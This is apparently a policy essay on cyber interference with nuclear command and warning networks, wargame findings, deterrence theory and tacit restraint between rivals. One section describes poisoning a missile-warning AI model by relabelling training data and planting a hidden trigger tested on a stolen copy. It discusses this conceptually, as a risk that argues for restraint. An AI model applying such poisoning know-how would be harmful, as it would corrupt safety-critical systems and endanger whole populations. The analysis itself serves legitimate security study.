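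The first Trump administration's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances", which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". According to Klare's *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?* (2019), the Obama administration's 2010 review had not identified cyberattacks as grounds for a nuclear response. Klare also quotes a leaked draft of the 2018 review that referred to attacks on American NC3 "in space and cyberspace". The final version omits those words from the passage, but Klare still reads it as covering cyberattacks.

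Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, objected that using nuclear weapons to deter cyberattacks in general "certainly does not make any sense". General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, softened the threat by saying "context matters", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*. The Biden administration issued its own review in 2022, so the 2018 wording is evidence of what an American government has been willing to threaten, not of current policy.

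Both threats concern interference that does serious damage, and neither clearly covers spying, which is where Acton's account begins. An intelligence service could therefore convince itself that copying files from a warning network falls below the threshold. The victim might disagree, because it could not tell copying from preparation for an attack.

### How people have reacted to cyberattacks

Research on how people respond to cyberattacks gives less reason for alarm. In survey experiments published in 2019 by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, American respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack, even when they judged the two comparable in magnitude.

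Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) cite this work in a debate over whether the response to an attack depends on its effects or its means. If only effects mattered, a government would respond the same way whether hackers disabled a radar or bombers destroyed it. The 2018 review follows roughly this logic. The means also mattered to the survey respondents, which weakens the argument that fear leads to early action.

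The surveys are an imperfect guide to a nuclear crisis. Their respondents could compare the harm from different attacks, while a leader who finds an intruder in a warning network may not know what harm the intruder has done. The public may also never hear of the intrusion. Perkovich and colleagues suggest that secrecy may reduce the risk of escalation, because leaders escape public pressure to respond. But secrecy may also prevent the public's reluctance to retaliate from restraining leaders.

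Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, came closer to the nuclear case with a wargame for 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of an invented state in a territorial dispute with a comparable nuclear power, and the game had a low-intensity and a high-intensity scenario. The researchers randomly gave each team a way into the rival's NC3, a weakness in its own, both or neither. If fear of losing the ability to retaliate leads to early nuclear use, the effect should have appeared in teams with a weakness, but the researchers found no immediate incentive for such use. In a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, Schneider recalls that uncertainty about cyber operations confused her players, made them anxious and slowed them down.

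The weakness did, however, encourage teams to hand launch authority to lower commanders or to rely on automated launch. Acton foresees similar steps outside a crisis. Worried states might remove the electronic locks on their weapons for fear that hackers could use them to block a launch, or delegate authority to officers who can issue a launch order without electronic communications. The argument for restraint therefore probably needs amending, because a state that learns of a vulnerability in its command network may loosen the controls that prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch, even if it does not strike early. Its rival has reason to fear that too, though the danger builds more slowly and is easier to ignore.

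A game can't reproduce the discovery of a real intruder, which may frighten people more than a weakness in a scenario does. Real events provide little evidence either. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, an essay from the Biden years, notes that there was no experience of cyber operations in a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The arithmetic shows why the record from calm periods is a poor guide to a crisis.

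The Indian missile strike near Pakistan's nuclear command centres in May 2025 is a physical comparison for interference with these AI systems. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons in that conflict, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. One case proves little, but it gives reason to doubt that such attacks automatically lead to nuclear use.

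### Why corrupting a model could backfire

Most of these reasons for restraint apply to any computer network that supports nuclear forces. Machine learning adds others, because an intruder who alters a model may not know what the altered model will do. Acton explains that attackers usually can't test malicious software on the real target, since the owner would fix the vulnerability after discovering the software. They have to rely on simulations, which are only as good as their intelligence about the target.

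A model is harder still to simulate. An intruder who relabels training examples to hide one kind of missile changes parameters that the model also uses for other inputs, so its outputs for those may change too. The size of that side effect depends on the rest of the data, the training method and whether the owner later retrains the model, and the intruder is unlikely to know all of this. Perkovich and colleagues expect that AI could make command systems harder for both their own operators and adversaries to understand.

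The side effect could be a false alarm, and any response would target the intruder's own country. Suppose, in another invented example, that a warning model examines 100,000 harmless objects a year and the tampering makes it misclassify one in 50,000 as a missile. That adds two false alarms a year. Human officers with other sensors would probably dismiss them, but one might come during a crisis. The intruder's country would bear this risk for as long as the model ran, while any military gain would come mainly in a war.

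An intruder who corrupts a model may also be unable to undo the change. Deleting its tools and leaving, as a spy can, won't repair the damage if the owner has since copied the model to isolated computers or used its output to train another. The remaining way to repair it is to tell the owner, which means confessing to an attack on the owner's warning system, perhaps when the owner most needs to trust it.

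All this would deter a careless intruder more than a skilled one. A skilled intruder who stole a full copy of the model and its training data could test the change on that copy first, and could try to plant a hidden trigger that leaves the model's other answers almost unchanged. Such a theft would be hard. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) points to the operational difficulties of gaining remote access to nuclear command systems. Spying avoids all the risks of changing the model. The argument also rests on how machine learning works in general, not on any publicly known attack.

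### Whether the intruder sees the danger

These dangers will restrain a government only if its leaders recognise them before approving an operation, and the wargame is discouraging on this point. Schneider and colleagues found the riskiest behaviour among teams with a way into the rival's network. This access made them overconfident and more inclined to put nuclear forces on alert and to launch counterforce campaigns, which are attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces or their command system. Kier and colleagues warn of similar overconfidence when each side knows the holes it has found in the other's network but not those in its own. Both may then overrate their position and expect the other to back down.

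Secrecy adds to the problem. According to Perkovich and colleagues, the people who run cyber operations and nuclear command work in separate, closed communities, and senior leaders may be unaware of the risks one group creates for the other. An operator may not realise that a target has a nuclear role. Schneider says that during the Cold War everyone knew what the infrared warning satellites were for. AI can now merge their data with data from many other sensors, some of them civilian, in a few central locations, and a rival might attack one of those locations without considering its nuclear role.

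Acton proposes that a government considering such an operation review it more strictly. Analysts who understand foreign leaders would help assess it, and planners would have to offer at least one option that left nuclear systems alone. In the United States, only the president could approve interference that directly affected another country's nuclear forces or command system. Acton concedes that the review would be hard to do fairly, because the intelligence or military benefit of an operation is immediate and obvious, while the catastrophe it might cause is improbable.

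## Why might a rival interfere anyway?

A government that fears a nuclear attack gains if the attacker's command system fails, because crews that never receive a launch order do not fire their missiles. Self-interest can therefore favor interference as well as restraint. The government may also want to learn its rival's plans, and may believe it can spy undetected. These motives are strongest in a severe crisis, when interference is also most dangerous, and they are stronger for some nuclear powers than for others.

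### Stopping missiles before launch

Counterforce aims to limit the damage that an opponent's nuclear weapons can do. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) calls NC3 a particularly attractive target for it, because disrupting the command system weakens the whole arsenal without the attacker having to destroy each weapon. If a state has 40 mobile missiles hidden in forests, for example, an enemy trying to disarm it must find and hit all of them before any crew launches. Delaying the launch order by two hours would give the enemy's aircraft two more hours to search. Planners call such efforts "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a timeline.

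The idea of such interference predates modern hacking. During the Cold War, an East German intelligence officer obtained documents on an American programme called Canopy Wing. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications immediately before an attack, and to imitate commanders' voices by computer to give aircraft and submarines false orders. The details remain sketchy. More recently, according to a report that Lindsay cites, the United States may have manipulated data inside North Korea's missile systems as part of an effort against the country's weapons programme. Lindsay sees many difficulties with such methods.

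AI gives an attacker another way to delay a launch. A corrupted warning model that failed to report incoming missiles would delay the order to retaliate. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the temptation to interfere depends partly on how the warning network is structured. Modern warning data comes from many different sensors, so disabling one satellite achieves little, and disabling most of the sensors would take a separate break-in for each type. But an attacker who disabled the few large centres that merge the data might leave the whole state without warning of an attack.

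Schneider considers several ways to interfere. Cutting a centre's electricity or cooling would probably not work for long, because the centre should have backups such as generators, so this would suit only an attacker ready to strike at once. Breaking into the cables and radio links is very hard. She thinks altering the data is the most dangerous method, because the algorithms that sort it are particularly open to manipulation. The command posts that issue launch orders would be even more valuable targets, but she ranks them as the hardest to reach.

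Military habit also works against restraint. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, writes that the American military fully expects and plans to attack enemy communications, without accounting for the escalation that might follow. He is not sure that civilian leaders understand this, and suggests that they might approve "conventional" attacks whose consequences are not conventional. He wants planners to separate attacks meant to disrupt communications from attacks on other targets that disrupt them as a side effect, and to weigh such disruption much as they weigh harm to civilians. Despite his worry about escalation, he expressly does not propose a ban on attacking communications, and commanders who expect to fight a war are unlikely to be more willing to accept one.

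The best reply to the case for counterforce is that the attack has to work almost perfectly. If the enemy in the example silences 36 of the 40 missiles, the other four can still destroy cities. The silence is also temporary. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone planned to use Canopy Wing without also striking Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviet Union would have restored its communications and then expected the worst. An attacker therefore has to follow the disruption with a massive strike or gain very little from it. The defender can make the disruption even less attractive by adding duplicate data centres and command posts, which Schneider calls the safest and most expensive option.

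This reply is much weaker once a government believes that a nuclear attack is coming whatever it does. Even a clumsy operation might then save millions of its citizens if it cut the number of incoming missiles from 40 to four. But Lindsay stresses that an operation against NC3 needs lengthy reconnaissance, testing and rehearsal, and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, a simpler target, took years. A government that wants the option in a war therefore has to enter the network in peacetime and risk the owner discovering it at the worst time.

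### Spying that reassures

Some intruders have defensive intentions. Lindsay notes that a state might probe a rival's NC3 to verify that the rival has a capable and credible deterrent, which in most situations would promote stability. A government certain of retaliation has little reason to risk a first strike. A state with access to a rival's command traffic can also learn the reason for movements that look threatening from outside.

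Bracken's account of 11 September 2001 shows how useful that could be. By coincidence, a long-planned nuclear exercise called for loading live warheads onto B-52 bombers at Barksdale in Louisiana and other bases. The Pentagon also wanted to raise the alert level in response to the attacks. Bracken thinks Russian intelligence probably noticed the exercise, since it has long posted observers near major American bases. The observers could not have known that the loading and the alert had separate causes. Vladimir Putin sought reassurance about the alert, but the White House could not reach President Bush to respond. A spy who had read the exercise orders could have told Moscow that the bombers were taking part in a drill.

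The owner still can't tell such a spy from an attacker, and Lindsay notes that Stuxnet began as reconnaissance before it sabotaged the machinery. Gartzke and Lindsay also argue that private knowledge of an opponent's weakness increases the incentive to exploit it, so a government that starts spying for reassurance may end up considering an attack. Cimbala (2022), in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, adds that intrusive reconnaissance could "succeed" in a way that makes the crisis harder to manage, because both governments need working networks to understand what is happening.

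Governments can get some of the reassurance from satellites, intercepted radio signals and telephone calls, though calling failed in 2001. They would still lose something valuable by promising never to spy on NC3, and would probably be more reluctant to promise that than to promise not to corrupt a warning model, since corrupting the model reassures nobody.

### A weapon that nobody can show

Acton's account of inadvertent escalation begins when the owner finds an intruder, but Gartzke and Lindsay think an intruder whom the owner never finds is the greater danger. They start by observing that nuclear weapons are unusual because a state can display them without making them much weaker. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. This made the threat believable, and an enemy who knew about the missiles still couldn't stop them all.

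This openness helps to prevent war. In the theory that Gartzke and Lindsay use, two states often fight because they disagree about who would win and what each side would lose. If they agreed, they could usually find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. Visible nuclear arsenals make the two sides' estimates more similar, since both can see that a war would be a disaster.

A cyber operation usually works only while it is secret. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers closed the holes it used within weeks of its discovery. A government that has found a way to block a rival's launch orders therefore can't use it as a threat. The rival will take a vague threat for a bluff, and can repair its network if the threat is detailed enough to be convincing. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

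An invented example shows what happens when the two are combined. States A and B both claim a territory that is worth 10 units to A. Nuclear retaliation by B would cost A 1,000 units. (The example leaves out the other costs of war.) Let *r* be the probability that B could retaliate. A prefers fighting to giving up the territory if

1,000*r* < 10, or *r* < 1%.

B believes that its forces are in order and that *r* is close to 100%. It expects A to back down, so it stands firm. But A has secretly broken into B's command network and puts *r* at 0.5%. A would then lose only 5 units on average by fighting, so it stands firm too. B would offer a compromise if it knew about the break-in, but A can't reveal it, because B would fix the network and *r* would return to nearly 100%. The two are heading for war even though each is acting sensibly on what it knows.

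The outcome changes if B's technicians find something. Gartzke and Lindsay work through the possibilities for a crisis in which each side is trying to make the other back down first:

| What B's technicians find | If B's network is in fact sound | If A has in fact compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely, since only A knows that the balance has changed |
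| A compromise they cannot repair | A can gain concessions by bluffing, or B may use its weapons for fear of losing them | A can gain concessions for a short time, or B may use its weapons for fear of losing them |
| A compromise they repair | The balance is as before, but B trusts A less | The balance is as before, but B trusts A less |

A government might find interference hard to resist even though it is bad for both sides, because any single operation seems to offer protection against nuclear attack with little downside, provided it stays hidden. Gartzke and Lindsay expect states that believe they can keep such an operation hidden to find it irresistible.

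The argument is weakest in requiring A, in this example, to be more than 99% sure that B can't retaliate. Real operations seldom justify such confidence, and an attacker who corrupted an AI model should be even less sure, because the effects are hard to test. Lindsay still rates this as the most dangerous of the 21 routes he lists from cyber operations to nuclear war, despite the difficulty of such operations. B might also assume that someone has compromised its network and behave more cautiously. Gartzke and Lindsay accept this, but they expect states to underestimate their own weakness. A great deal therefore depends on whether leaders judge these chances realistically.

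### What players did with a way in

The wargame by Schneider and colleagues tested that judgement. Teams learned from cards whether they had a way into the rival's NC3, a weakness in their own, both or neither. The cards described a team's own attack and the rival's in nearly the same words. Each attack had a high probability of success and would cut off the victim's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. In the milder scenario, the rival stirred up a revolt in a border region and seized it. In the severe one, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

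In the milder crisis, 45% of teams that had access to a rival's system and no weakness of their own used that access. Teams that also had a weakness used their access about half as often, so fear of retaliation in kind restrained some of them. That restraint disappeared in the severe crisis.

| What the cards gave the team | Attacked the rival's NC3 by cyber means, severe crisis | Put nuclear forces on alert, milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
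|---|---|---|---|
| A way in | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| A way in and a weakness | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness | Just over 30%, together with the teams that had neither | 28% | None |
| Neither | Just over 30%, together with the teams that had a weakness only | 28% | None |

The 30% is perhaps the oddest result. Those teams had no way into the rival's network, but they wrote one into their plans anyway, and many made it the centre of the plan. Players were also more confident in their own attack than in the rival's, although the doubts written on the cards were the same for both. When asked why they had used their attack, players most often said they wanted to limit the rival's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the severe crisis, 43 teams wrote explicitly about counterforce. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack against NC3, and about half of the 39 combined it with attacks by other means,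 such as air strikes.

Many players also thought a cyberattack was less likely to escalate than the alternatives because it was covert. Schneider's 2026 article gives this view some support. It reviews large collections of cases, studies of wars, games and surveys, and reports that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises, though that record is a poor guide to a nuclear crisis.

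Teams with only a weakness mostly held back. In the milder crisis, about 60% of their players said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear use, and some explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. Some teams handed launch authority to lower commanders. One of these, which also had a way into the rival's network, authorised its commanders to launch in response to a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the rival. If a real state did this, corrupting its warning model could trigger a nuclear response without any decision by its leaders.

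A government can trust the differences between groups more than the exact percentages. Because the researchers dealt the cards at random, those differences probably reflect the cards and not the kinds of people who held them. But if the teams were divided evenly, each condition had fewer than 30 teams, and the 21% that used nuclear weapons amounts to about six. No live opponent responded to the teams' moves, and the severe scenario did not depend on what they had done in the milder one, so reckless choices had no consequences in the game. Seven in ten players were American. The game tested an attack that stopped launches outright, not one that corrupted an AI model.

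The researchers also made the attack far more powerful than they thought likely. It changed the players' behaviour, but the game can't show whether a less reliable attack would have done the same. If the powerful attack had made no difference, the researchers could have concluded that weaker ones wouldn't either. Rivals might therefore hold back if they doubted an attack would work, and the researchers note that states can create that doubt by building networks with more command posts and more routes between them. They still warn that a norm of restraint towards NC3 "may be difficult to reach". The players had strong reasons to hold back in a severe crisis, but at least four in five of those able to attack did so.

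### Large forces against small arsenals

The two states in the game were equally strong, which real nuclear rivals seldom are. The researchers asked players how a stronger or a weaker opponent would have changed their plans. In each case, at least 40% said they would have done more in cyberspace. Inequality gives each side its own reasons to interfere.

A stronger state might interfere for counterforce purposes, since disabling a rival's nuclear missiles is far more realistic when there are a few dozen than when there are a thousand. Lindsay therefore considers the most dangerous pair to be a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences facing a nuclear power with strong cyber forces, such as North Korea and the United States. Cimbala makes a related point about disarmament. The huge Cold War arsenals had so much duplication that a fairly simple command system was enough, but a state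 with a small force may fear losing all of it and lean towards striking first.

If Washington promised to leave North Korea's systems alone, it would give up a possible means of protecting American cities from a government that it does not trust to stay rational in a crisis. But Gartzke and Lindsay see a terrible dilemma, because a secret operation that might limit the damage of a war also makes the war more likely. North Korea would go to the brink believing that its deterrent still worked. It could be just as bad if North Korea discovered the operation. Its 2022 nuclear law threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is on the horizon, and Schneider thinks a small hint that its command system is vulnerable might be enough to convince them of this. The United States may also be less tempted to interfere than it was in 2016, when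 Gartzke and Lindsay described a North Korea with a dozen or so bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them. North Korea has since tested intercontinental missiles.

A weaker state has more to gain from a rule that protects its command system, but it may also want to attack the other side's. In a passage that Cimbala quotes, Bracken suggests that an enemy of the United States could use cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons to blind American reconnaissance. American weapons would then lose their precision, and Washington might back off for fear of killing civilians. The attacker would be trying to survive a conventional war, but if the same satellites and AI software also served nuclear warning, the attack would damage that too. A state losing a conventional war is unlikely to spare such a target merely because of its nuclear role, unless it expects the consequences to be worse than defeat.

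Restraint should come more easily between the United States and Russia or China. Lindsay rates the risk for these three as moderate, because each has forces that could retaliate, competent cyber defences or both. Gartzke and Lindsay are less confident, because the United States aimed Canopy Wing at the Soviet Union even though it was the most capable opponent the United States ever had. Anything the United States develops for use against North Korea might also work against Chinese systems, and Beijing can't easily check which country it is meant for.

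India and Pakistan are closer to equals in nuclear weapons, but India has much larger conventional forces, and Pakistan relies on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to offset them. That gives India a counterforce motive and Pakistan a reason to fear for its command system. In 2016 Gartzke and Lindsay thought that weak defences might tempt both countries but that neither might have the skill to exploit them. That assessment is now ten years old and gives little reason for confidence. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of articles on the subject, describes how non-nuclear technologies that could weaken a retaliatory strike are spreading to more states. The strongest argument for restraint between India and Pakistan is the short distance between them. Missiles cross it in minutes, so an Indian operation that confused Pakistan's warning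 system would leave Pakistani officers almost no time to find out that the fault was in the software.

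## Can restraint hold if nobody declares it?

Two rivals that would both suffer from a corrupted warning system could each leave the other's system alone and watch whether the other does the same, without signing or announcing anything. Downs and Rocke (2011) call this tacit bargaining in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, a Cold War article that its publisher put online much later. A state tries to influence another's choices through its own behaviour instead of through diplomacy. For example, a state at war may not use chemical weapons, in the hope that its opponent won't either. Such bargains have worked between bitter enemies, but they usually depended on each side seeing what the other was doing, which is very hard for AI in nuclear forces.

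### Limits that rivals can find without talking

Two governments that never discuss a limit still have to settle on the same one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes an informal experiment on how people do this. Players acted as two commanders who had to divide a stretch of land without communicating. Each drew a line on a map for their troops to occupy, and the troops would clash if the lines overlapped or left much of a gap. Most players drew their line along the river. The 15 who avoided it produced 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have prevented a clash. The river worked because both commanders could see it and nothing else on the map stood out as much, even though it wasn't especially fair to either of them.

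Schelling calls such a solution a focal point, and he concludes that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. His best-known example is poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely held back from using on each other. They could have settled on a milder rule, such as gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces or only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer. But any rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions of how much, where and when, which a rule of no gas avoided. Each side could only guess what rule the other had in mind, and "no gas" was the guess most likely to match.

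The restraint in this example was not purely tacit, because the European powers had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned chemical weapons in war. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of long extracts from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, includes his explanation that the protocol supplied a rule both sides could keep if they chose, and fear of retaliation made them keep it. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons, and its enemies did not bomb American bases in Japan. Schelling writes that when adversaries communicate through actions, "there is little room for fine print".

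*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, lists restraints that Schelling thought Washington and Moscow were already observing without an agreement, some of them close to non-interference with NC3. Both kept patrolling bombers behind lines that the other side could recognise and probably monitor. Neither harassed the other's strategic forces or jammed its military communications, though he added in a footnote, "Not yet, that is, or not very much". He was unsure whether they would leave each other's reconnaissance satellites alone, which they later did. The list is one scholar's impression, and Canopy Wing, the American plans to block Soviet communications in a war, shows that a state can hold back in peacetime while preparing to interfere in wartime.

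Both countries had also stopped testing nuclear weapons, with no signed document and no right of inspection. Schelling thought they had probably kept to this, "except possibly for the most easily disguised tests", because each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, about a year after his essay appeared. Schelling's exception for easily disguised tests could also apply to interference with software, which is easy to disguise.

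A tacit rule for these AI systems could at least be simple. "Stay out of nuclear warning and command networks" would be the equivalent of "no gas", while "look but don't touch" would be the equivalent of "some gas", because the access used to spy on a network can often be used to interfere with it too. Unfortunately, the simple rule would require governments to give up a kind of spying they value.

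The rule would also lack a conspicuous boundary such as a river, because few outsiders know which data centre merges a country's missile warnings. Schelling adds that a government bargaining informally has to make clear exactly how it is behaving, and why, so that its rival can work out a matching response. Turning a bomber back at a line does this, but refraining from hacking does not, because the rival sees nothing happen.

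### When the other side misreads the move

Downs and Rocke cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that shows how visible a move can be. Garwin suggested that the United States send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos, put half its bombers into storage, and then give Moscow six weeks to follow. Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) later recommended reciprocal unilateral measures as an alternative to treaties, for a period when states could cut weapons quickly but still needed to coordinate.

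A cooperative gesture can fail even when the rival can see it. Downs and Rocke simulated arms races in which a state makes such a gesture without knowing its rival's strategy. The rival might match it, answer with a smaller one or keep building. The simulation also included bias in how states judge each other. Downs and Rocke remark that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining "almost impossible" and that a smaller one would be "historically naive". On that view, tacit bargaining has little margin for further misjudgement, even when states are judging something as visible as a stock of missiles.

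In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (2011, first published in 1985), Downs, Rocke and Siverson identify several reasons why a state may be uncertain about its rival. The rival may misrepresent what it is doing, or intelligence about it may be poor. The state may misinterpret what it sees, or one of the governments may not fully control its own forces. All of these problems could affect a nuclear warning network. An intruder can deny responsibility, and the owner's technicians can miss the intrusion or blame a rival for a criminal's software. An intelligence agency might also continue an operation that its leaders believe has ended. These problems can leave the network's owner unsure whether any interference has occurred, whereas in an ordinary arms race they distort a state's estimate of how many weapons its rival has.

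The Vietnam War gave Schelling's critics another reason for doubt. Schelling advised John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, and Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* presumes that his theories shaped what McNaughton expected from the 1965 bombing campaign. Schelling later denied any direct influence on American policy. A critic on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) argues that his approach assumed both sides would understand a message sent by force in much the same way. If the United States destroyed a quarter of Hanoi and spared the rest, North Vietnam was supposed to recognise both American power and American restraint. The critic contends that neither the message nor the recipient is so clear.

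This objection is stronger against carefully measured violence than against a simple limit such as "no nuclear weapons". It applies well to an intruder who hopes to show moderation by choosing targets carefully inside a network. The intruder might corrupt only the model that tracks short-range missiles and regard this as a limited act, but the owner would see an enemy in its warning system.

### What cheating costs when it is seldom caught

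Suppose that both governments correctly interpret every act of interference they discover. Restraint still depends on how often they discover it. A simple game with invented payoffs shows why. In each period, say a year, each government either restrains itself or interferes, and receives the following:

| | Rival restrains | Rival interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Government interferes | 5 | 1 |

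If the game lasts one period, each government does better by interfering, whatever its rival does. But if both interfere, each receives 1 instead of the 3 it would receive if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (2013), the political scientist James Fearon notes that other scholars have described arms levels this way.

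Repetition gives the governments a reason to hold back. Suppose each restrains itself until it catches the other cheating, and then interferes for good. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one, and *q* the chance that its rival catches it if it cheats in a given period. Cheating once brings an immediate gain of 2, because the government gets 5 instead of 3. If the rival catches it, the government loses 2 in every later period, because it gets 1 instead of 3. The first of those losses counts as 2*d* today, the next as 2*d*², and so on, which adds up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The government faces this loss only with probability *q*, so restraint pays when

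*q* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, or *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

If the rival catches every cheat, the threshold is 0.5, so even a government that cares half as much about next year as about this one would hold back. If the rival catches one cheat in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.91.

A crisis makes restraint harder to sustain, because *d* also depends on whether the government expects the arrangement to last. Suppose the government gives next year a weight of 0.95 in calm times, then comes to think there is a 20% chance of a war that would end the arrangement. The weight falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Restraint would now be the better choice only if the rival caught nearly a third of violations. Similarly, in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, fear of retaliation in kind restrained some teams in the milder crisis but not in the severe one.

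In practice, a government can also mistake a technical fault or a criminal's break-in for cheating by the other. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each period that one of the two governments does so. Since a single apparent discovery of cheating ends restraint for good, restraint will last 1/0.05 = 20 periods on average even if neither government ever cheats. There is a slightly better than even chance that it will end within 14 periods.

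False alarms also make cheating more attractive, because a government has less to lose when a mistake may soon end the arrangement anyway. In effect, the weight on the next period falls from *d* to 0.95*d*, which raises the threshold:

| Chance per period of catching a cheat | Weight needed without false alarms | Weight needed with a 5% chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
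| 50% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.95 | None is high enough |

In the last row, even a government that cared as much about the distant future as about the present would do better to cheat.

If the rivals forgive, a false alarm suspends restraint only for a while, but the suspension has to be long enough to deter cheating. With a weight of 0.95 on the next period and no false alarms, two periods are enough if the rival detects all cheating. If it detects one case in ten, the suspension has to last 15 periods, so a false alarm would still interrupt restraint for a long time. Better tools for finding intruders would help tacit restraint more than a greater willingness to forgive.

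The game also assumes that a victim will carry out its threat to interfere in return. With these payoffs it will, because mutual interference is worth 1 to the victim and tolerating the cheating is worth 0. But if mutual interference could start a nuclear war, its value might be well below 0. The victim would then be better off tolerating the cheating, and a rival who knew this would have little reason to fear retaliation.

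### Restraint that looks like stealth

Weak detection also hides restraint. Suppose state A has never touched state B's warning model. B's technicians find a working model and no trace of an intruder in the records. They would find the same thing if A had corrupted the model and escaped notice. With most weapons there is something to observe. Schelling describes the American and Soviet understandings on force levels as a "half-conscious, inarticulate dialogue" that each side could check only with its own intelligence, but bombers and missile silos were large enough for intelligence services to count.

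A would earn B's confidence slowly if B rarely catches intruders. Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to interfere every year or never, and has a 10% chance of catching an intruder in any year. After one year of finding nothing, B would still put the chance that A is interfering at 47%, and after ten such years at 26%. If B instead had a 50% chance of catching an intruder each year, its estimate would fall to 33% after one year of finding nothing and to about 0.1% after ten.

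If government A holds back without declaring it, government B has little to reciprocate. B may hold back too, but it would be deciding independently of A. People inside either government's intelligence services can then argue that the other side is probably interfering already, so their own side shouldn't give up the advantage. The absence of detected intrusions can't refute that argument, since a skilled intruder would avoid detection.

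### What rivals have kept quiet about

Rivals sometimes cooperate in secret. In *Secret Wars*, Carson (2018) finds that when powerful states intervene covertly in foreign wars, other major powers almost always detect it but often help keep it secret. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American pilots for two years. American officials knew, and declassified intelligence documents show that they tried to conceal it, according to Arbitter (2020) in *Book Review*.

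Carson attributes this silence to fear of escalation. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains that keeping an intervention secret hides it from hawkish citizens and politicians who might demand a stronger response. Other governments can also take the secrecy as a sign that the intervention will remain limited. Carson calls the mutual silence "collusion", but a review in Lawfare points out that he mostly means tacit cooperation, not an explicit arrangement.

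A government that discovered that a rival had broken into its nuclear warning network could follow this example by fixing the vulnerability and saying nothing in public. But in Korea, both governments could see what they were keeping quiet about, and their silence limited the consequences of the Soviet pilots' intervention without stopping the pilots from fighting. Silence might even encourage interference with AI systems, because an intruder who expected the victim to say nothing would have less to fear from being discovered.

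The evidence is also limited in scope. Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars* notes that Carson's theory applies to limited wars, in which some of the outside powers hold back part of their strength. His cases run from the Spanish Civil War to the Soviet war in Afghanistan. A government that fears for its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike may worry less about hawkish newspapers than about being attacked within the hour.

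### How a rival might learn of secret restraint

A government can show restraint after a rival catches it interfering. Suppose B finds A's software in its warning network, removes it and privately tells A. If A stops trying to get in, B may notice the change over the following years, especially if A used to try often. This suits tacit bargaining because A communicates through its conduct. But B can be sure only that A has lost the tool B found. A might have stopped trying because it has a better-hidden one.

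Private messages could explain what conduct alone cannot. Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026), another set of extracts from *Arms and Influence*, describes a British attempt in 1912. Winston Churchill had learned that Germany planned to buy about a quarter more battleships than he expected. The British cabinet sent a minister to Berlin to say that Britain would keep to its building plan if Germany kept to its original one, but would otherwise build two ships for every extra German one. Schelling concludes that nothing was lost by trying, though the naval race continued. If A privately told B that it had stayed out of B's warning network, B could not check this by counting, as Britain and Germany could with each other's ships.

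A less direct method is to let a rival learn from discussions that are not addressed to it. Schelling describes how Soviet writers on military strategy read Western comments on their book and quietly softened some of its more extreme claims in the second edition. A government could likewise let foreign analysts learn of its internal rules. If Congress debated Acton's proposal that only the president may approve interference with another country's nuclear command system, Moscow and Beijing would hear of it without a message from Washington. They could not tell from the debate whether a president had approved such an operation, but they would learn that American officials considered it dangerous.

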